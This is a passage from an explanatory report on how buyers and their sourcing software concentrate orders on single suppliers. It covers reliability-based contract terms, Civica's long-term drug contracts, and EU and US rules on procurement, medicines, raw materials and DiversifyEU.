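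This corrects a real mistake, but the software still gives the whole order to one supplier. The method usually covers costs that the buyer can find in its accounts and assign to a particular supplier. It often omits the cost of a shortage that has not yet happened. It also often omits the higher price the buyer may pay in three years if A leaves, because that cost depends on how the buyer divides the order, not on either supplier alone. To include it, the buyer needs a term for the whole award, such as the replacement cost in the retention model.

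### Contracts that reward reliability

Winning a contract can keep a supplier in business without giving it an incentive to deliver reliably. The buyer can write that incentive into the contract in several ways.

| Contract term | How an algorithm can include it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failing to supply | Compare bids that already include the penalty | The supplier may be unable to pay, or may not bid |
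| Payment for reserve capacity | Add a price and a quantity for reserved units | The capacity may not exist when the buyer needs it |
| Longer commitment | Treat each contract length as a separate bid and add up costs over all years | The buyer may be stuck with a high price, and newcomers must wait |
| Guaranteed volume | Set a minimum quantity for each year | The buyer pays even if its own demand falls |

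Penalties require the least information from the buyer. Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of failing and B a 1 per cent chance, and the contract sets a penalty of $15 per missing unit. A must add 75 cents to its price to cover the expected penalty, and B only 15 cents. Their bids become $10.75 and $10.55, so even software that compares only prices now chooses the more reliable supplier. The buyer does not need to estimate these risks, as long as the suppliers know their own and expect the buyer to enforce the penalty. Penalties also worked best in Galdin's simulation of drug shortages.

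Unlike a penalty, which only gives the buyer money, reserve capacity can replace missing units. In the earlier example of an equal split, each supplier's ability to raise output from 50 to 80 units reduced the average shortage by 2.85 units. If a missing unit costs $30, that reduction is worth $85.50 per purchase, so the buyer could pay up to about $1.42 for each of the 60 units the two suppliers hold in reserve. In the software, a supplier's ordered and reserved units together must not exceed its capacity, and its emergency deliveries must not exceed its reserve.

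Longer commitments and guaranteed volumes give a supplier a reason to repair machines or add a production line, because it knows it will have orders. They give it less reason to deliver on time once it has the contract, so they work better with a penalty or a required stock. To avoid depending on one supplier for years, a buyer can limit the share of its volume under any one long contract and let contracts end in different years.

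### Civica's long-term contracts

Civica, an American non-profit drug company, combines several of these terms. Seven health systems and three philanthropic organisations founded it in 2018 to reduce shortages. Member hospitals commit to buying about half of their expected volume of a drug from Civica for three to ten years. In return, Civica guarantees delivery, charges all members the same price and keeps six months of stock. It began by hiring other manufacturers with spare capacity.

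Parasrampuria, Beleche and colleagues (2024) studied Civica for the US health department in *Impacts of a Nonprofit Membership-Based Pharmaceutical Company on Volume of Generic Drugs*. They used national sales data from 2017 to 2022 to compare Civica's 64 products with the same drugs, in the same form and strength, from 88 conventional companies. Civica sold its first drugs in 2020.

By the end of 2022 it was selling 47.7 million units a quarter, about twice as many as its average competitor, but it had only 2.6 per cent of sales of these drugs. Twenty-eight of its products had been in shortage at some point since 2017, and 53 were essential medicines. Long commitments evidently attracted supply of drugs that other makers often failed to provide.

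Civica's median price was 4 per cent below its competitors' when it launched its first products, but 8 per cent above by the end of 2022. The middle half of its products then ranged from about the same price as competitors' products to 38 per cent higher. A hospital that pays 8 per cent more on half of its volume spends 4 per cent more on the drug overall, about the same as the extra cost of splitting the order between A and B. For drugs that had been in shortage, Civica's average price at the end of 2022 was about half that of its competitors, although this average also depends on which drugs each company sold most.

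The study did not measure whether hospitals had fewer shortages. Parasrampuria and colleagues cite earlier research in which Civica delivered 96 per cent of its guaranteed volume while wholesalers filled 86 per cent of orders, but the two figures cover different drugs. The study covers only one company, in its first three years of sales and during a pandemic, and cannot separate the effect of Civica's contracts from the effect of its non-profit status. Civica can also concentrate supply, since in some periods it sold all the units of some products.

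### Buyers who change suppliers often

A buyer that holds frequent auctions may still benefit from keeping several suppliers, as long as the auctions only change each supplier's share of its orders. The label buyer did this several times a year. A buyer that regularly drops suppliers for cheaper ones benefits less, because it may no longer be buying from A or B when the benefit of keeping B arrives. Suppliers also know the buyer's history, so winning half of one order may do little to persuade B to stay or to invest in spare capacity.

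Such a buyer may be right to keep switching suppliers of cardboard boxes, because many are available and approving a new one is cheap. If a medicine has two makers, A and B, the buyer can benefit when other hospitals pay to keep B in the market, because A then has to keep its price low for everyone. Each hospital would therefore prefer the others to pay the extra $40, and B may leave because too few do.

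Civica's members partly solve this problem by committing together. *Framework to Address Chronic Drug Shortages* (Colvill, Roades and Cordle, 2026) proposes that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pay hospitals to sign committed contracts with reliable makers of critical generics. Such a payment could cover the extra $40 in a hospital's award calculation. But Medicare would first need a trustworthy way to tell which makers are reliable, or it would pay hospitals to commit to suppliers that still fail.

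## What do governments now require of buyers?

A Medicare payment for committed contracts would leave each hospital free to choose its suppliers. Governments can also restrict that choice by banning price as the only criterion, requiring several winners or limiting how much a buyer takes from one source, and they can pay for stocks. Most of these rules bind only public buyers, so they do not change how private companies' sourcing algorithms award contracts. The European Union is planning an exception called DiversifyEU.

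| Rule | Effect on the award | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Public Procurement Act (proposed 2026) | Quality normally counts for at least 30% | Public buyers |
| EU Critical Medicines Act (as proposed in 2025) | Price cannot be the only criterion for critical medicines | Public buyers |
| German medicine tenders (2023) | Part of each antibiotic tender goes to makers using European ingredients | Public health insurers |
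| EU Net-Zero Industry Act (2024) | At most half of the value comes from a dominant country | Public buyers |
| EU Critical Raw Materials Act (2024) | None directly, but some firms must assess their supply risks | Large makers of strategic technologies |
| DiversifyEU (planned) | Possibly at least three suppliers and a cap on each | Private companies in selected sectors |
| US payments for medicine stocks (2024) | None, but Medicare pays for storage | Nobody, since hospitals can choose whether to take part |

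### Price as one criterion among several

Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, public buyers can already weigh quality against price, divide a purchase into lots and cap how many lots one bidder can win. The European Commission evaluated the directive and found that it did too little to make these choices common practice. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act.

The Act would make a mix of price and quality the standard basis for awards. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules* gives the minimum weight for quality as 30 per cent, or 50 per cent for labour-intensive contracts. Buyers could depart from this if they explain how they will otherwise ensure quality, such as through minimum requirements.

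South Africa's medicine tenders usually gave price 90 points out of 100, while the Act would normally allow at most 70. The lower limit may change fewer awards than it seems to. Suppose price counts for 70 points and quality for 30, and a bidder scores 10 points out of 100 more for quality than the cheapest bidder. This adds 3 points to its total, but it loses price points in proportion to how much more it charges, so the cheapest bidder still wins if the other's price is more than about 4.3 per cent higher.

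The quality criteria also need not cover security of supply. The environmental group Bellona objects that the definition of quality is too broad, because almost none of the criteria are mandatory and a buyer can use any of them alone. A hospital could meet the 30 per cent minimum with environmental criteria and still choose a supplier that often runs short. Unless the hospital divides the purchase, the highest-scoring bidder still wins all of it.

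In *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance expects the draft reform to have little effect on large purchases, which typically include quality criteria already. It would mainly affect smaller purchases, where awards on price alone have been more common. The Commission's internal review board first gave a negative opinion and later a positive one "with reservations", so the minimum weight may not survive negotiations.

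A less prominent clause on award criteria could matter more for supply security. These criteria must be linked to what the buyer is purchasing, and it was not entirely clear whether the supplier's own supply chain qualified. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reports that the draft accepts indirect links, which would settle the doubt. A hospital could then give points to a bidder whose ingredients come from two plants instead of one.

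### Rules for medicines and infant formula

The European Commission's March 2025 proposal for a Critical Medicines Act would ban public buyers from using price as the only criterion when they purchase critical medicines. They could instead reward or require stocks, several sources of supply, or timely delivery. If Europe depends heavily on one or a few outside countries for a medicine, buyers would have to favour, where justified, manufacturers that make much of it in the EU. Buyers could set these rules aside in exceptional cases because of market conditions or health budgets, when they would be most tempted to rely on a single cheap supplier.

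Germany has gone further for some medicines. Under a law in force since 2023, public insurers tendering for off-patent antibiotics must reserve part of the purchase for companies whose active ingredient comes from the EU or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. New rebate contracts must also require makers to hold about six months' stock. For children's medicines, the law ended rebate contracts and let makers raise prices.

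Setting aside part of the tender protects patients only if European makers bid and do not all depend on the same plant. Gaudette's comparison of supplier numbers ends in 2022, so it cannot show whether the reform attracted more makers. The stock requirement should help with supply interruptions of a few months even if the number of makers stays the same.

The United States kept sole-supplier contracts when it responded to the infant formula shortage. The Access to Baby Formula Act of 2022 requires new WIC contracts to include a plan for how the manufacturer will protect families if it recalls its products. It also lets the government relax programme rules during a shortage, so that families can buy other brands sooner. This flexibility corrects one way the contracts worsened the 2022 shortage, but it does not add a second producer.

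### Limits on dependence on one country

The Net-Zero Industry Act covers technologies such as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. If the Commission finds that one outside country provides more than half of the EU's supply of a technology or its main components, public buyers must source no more than half of a contract's value from that country. The limit also applies to the main components, so buyers can detect some dependence among their suppliers' suppliers, which counting bidders would miss. Buyers can waive the limit if it would raise costs by more than about 20 per cent.

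In the earlier example, suppose A is in the dominant country and B is elsewhere. Buying everything from A costs $1,020, and an equal split costs $1,060, only 4 per cent more. But buying everything from B also costs $1,060. The limit therefore reduces dependence on the dominant country but does not ensure that the buyer has two suppliers.

The act also covers government auctions that support renewable energy. Since the end of 2025, countries have had to apply criteria other than price, including resilience, to at least 30 per cent of the volume they auction each year, or to six gigawatts.

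The Critical Raw Materials Act sets a weaker limit. By 2030, no single outside country should provide more than 65 per cent of the EU's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material, such as lithium or the rare earths used in magnets. The benchmark applies to the EU as a whole, so a company can still buy everything from one country. A market that just met the benchmark, with two countries supplying 65 and 35 per cent, would have an HHI of 5,450 and could lose almost two thirds of its supply through one export ban.

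The act does require some private companies to assess their supply risks at least every three years. The duty applies to companies with more than 500 employees and over €150 million in turnover that use these materials in strategic technologies. They must find out where the materials come from and try to reduce serious weaknesses. This could provide the information about higher tiers that their sourcing software usually lacks, but the duty does not specify how the software should divide an order. The Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU outlined proposed amendments that would strengthen large companies' preparations and improve the coordination of stockpiles.

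The European Court of Auditors reported in 2026 that the EU was falling short of some of its raw materials targets. Its comparison covers how much Europe can produce, so it does not directly show whether companies have diversified their purchases.

### DiversifyEU

Chinese export controls, like those that cut off chip supplies from Nexperia's Dongguan plant, persuaded the Commission that voluntary diversification was too slow. The Commission plans to present DiversifyEU on 9 December 2026. Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026) describes DiversifyEU as part of a package that also includes a "kill switch" against economic coercion.

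The Commission has assessed 835 products. For more than 200 of them, the EU gets most of its imports from a single outside source, China in more than half of those cases, according to The News International's *EU plans tariffs and corporate aid to curb reliance on China* (2026). Among the medical goods Evenett examined, such dependence was more often on Germany or the United States. The first products on the Commission's list are permanent magnets, used in electric cars and wind turbines, and inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries. China supplies about 80 per cent of solar inverters.

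The obligations companies would face are less certain. In May, the Financial Times reported a draft that capped any one supplier at roughly 30 to 40 per cent of a company's purchases, with the rest coming from at least three suppliers in different countries, according to RANE's summary, *Brussels drafts rules to force supply chain diversification away from China* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in June that the Commission was considering a law requiring at least three sources in sensitive sectors (Blenkinsop, *EU weighs rules to cut reliance on China through broader supply chains*).

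In its September call for evidence, the Commission did not say which measures it would choose. Lowe (2026) complained about this vagueness in *Displacement Activity* and guessed that a three-supplier duty would apply when one country provides perhaps 40 per cent or more of the EU's supply.

A cap is easy to add to an award calculation, but its percentage affects both the price and the number of suppliers needed. In the example with suppliers A, B and C, a cap of 40 per cent splits the order into 40, 40 and 20 units. The buyer pays $1,094, about 7 per cent more than for A alone. With a cap of 30 per cent, three suppliers could provide only 90 of the 100 units, so the buyer would need a fourth.

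The law's effect also depends on whether it counts suppliers by company or by country. The call for evidence refers to dependence on a single supplier country. If the law counted only companies, a buyer could comply by using three firms with factories in the same Chinese province, and one export ban could stop them all. Counting only countries would let a buyer rely on a single firm with plants in three of them.

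The Commission is also considering tariffs, which, unlike a cap, give a cost-minimising algorithm no reason to use two suppliers. A 3 per cent tariff on A would raise its price to $10.30, still below B's $10.40, so A would keep the whole order. A 5 per cent tariff would raise A's price to $10.50 and move all 100 units to B. Supply across the market might still become more diverse if buyers have different second choices.

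### Industry's objections

The European carmakers' association, ACEA, told the Commission that several inputs have "little or no alternative supply base", including magnets and their rare earths, certain chips, displays and battery materials. It argues that companies can diversify only where other suppliers are commercially viable and have passed the necessary tests. The South China Morning Post's *Brussels wants industry to ditch Chinese suppliers. Businesses are pushing back* (2026) describes similar submissions from many other companies and associations.

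The truck maker Traton wants the EU to help create alternatives before it restricts purchases, since Europe "cannot regulate alternative supply into existence". Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, adds that a new supplier may itself depend on the original country. The Federation of German Industries supports diversification but opposes binding quotas, new reporting duties and tariffs. Ikea says it already considers supply risk, and that the time and money needed to develop new suppliers slow it down.

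Timing is also a problem. Industrial News' *EU weighs rules for supplier dependence* points out that other suppliers may not be ready if many companies must leave the same source at once. New mines, refineries and component plants take years to build. Until they open, a strict cap would mostly raise prices and make companies compete for the same few alternatives.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has defended the plan with the principle of "no critical dependence on a single supplier". This does not address ACEA's point that a second supplier does not always exist. The support measures planned alongside DiversifyEU address it better. They include financing for diversification, joint purchasing, stockpiles of raw materials and more recycling.

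ACEA's objection is convincing against a cap that takes effect immediately. A carmaker that could buy only 40 per cent of its magnets from its present source, and had no other source ready, would have to build fewer cars, so the law would cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

The argument is less convincing as a case against any obligation at all. A magnet maker outside China is unlikely to build a plant without orders, and each carmaker would rather have its competitors place the expensive first orders. A rule could break this deadlock if it first required long-term purchase commitments and introduced the cap only once the new plants were running. That would also largely meet Traton's demand.

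Ikea's argument is stronger for furniture than for medicines or basic chips. A company can consider its own supply risk carefully and still ignore the harm a shortage does to other people, but that harm is small when the product is furniture.

The Chinese business chamber in the EU also opposes excluding bidders by country of origin, even when the reason given is supply security. Global Times' *Chinese chamber opposes EU’s proposed public procurement regulations which exclude Chinese companies* (2026) reports the chamber's concern that the procurement proposal's preference for European suppliers could, together with other EU laws, shut Chinese companies out of areas such as clean energy. The chamber is defending its members' sales, but excluding bidders can leave a public buyer with fewer suppliers, especially if only one or two European firms make the product.

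### Paying for stocks and factories

The United States relies more on payments than on rules about how contracts are awarded. Since October 2024, Medicare has paid small independent hospitals for the cost of keeping a six-month supply of essential medicines. Hospitals cannot use the payment to start stockpiling a drug already in shortage, which would leave less of it for other hospitals. But small hospitals buy only a modest share of the country's medicines, so the programme can do little for total supply.

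In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to fill a national reserve with active ingredients for about 26 critical drugs, enough for six months and preferably made in America. This protects against an export ban on ingredients, but it would not help when a drug plant floods, as one did after Hurricane Helene, or has quality problems, because a reserve of ingredients cannot replace the plant.

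The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. It adds possible suppliers but does not require carmakers to buy from them. From December 2027, a separate law will bar federal agencies from buying certain electronics with chips from three Chinese makers, including the memory producer CXMT. Its purpose is security, but it also narrows the choice of suppliers in the memory market, which three other companies already dominate.

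An EU regulation on emergencies has applied since 29 May 2026. It lets the Commission buy goods on behalf of member states, or jointly with them, during a crisis, according to Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement*. This could stop governments bidding against each other, as many did for masks in 2020, though it would not by itself increase the number of masks.

### Does AI law cover procurement software?

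The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness, or serving as safety components in electricity and water supply. Choosing suppliers is not classified as high-risk, even for medicines. The act therefore doesn't require a company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers to assess whether the agent makes supply more concentrated.

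The 2014 procurement directive regulates the calculation more closely, but only for public buyers. They must normally publish the weights of their award criteria and, in an electronic auction, the formula that ranks the bids. This lets suppliers check the result, but it also prevents buyers from hiding how much they would pay for a second supplier. Anton and colleagues recommend hiding that amount so that bidders do not raise their prices.

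DiversifyEU could affect private companies' software indirectly, because a company subject to a three-supplier rule would have to add the rule to its software as a constraint. But the rule would apply to each company separately, so it would not stop similar AI agents from all choosing the same three suppliers.
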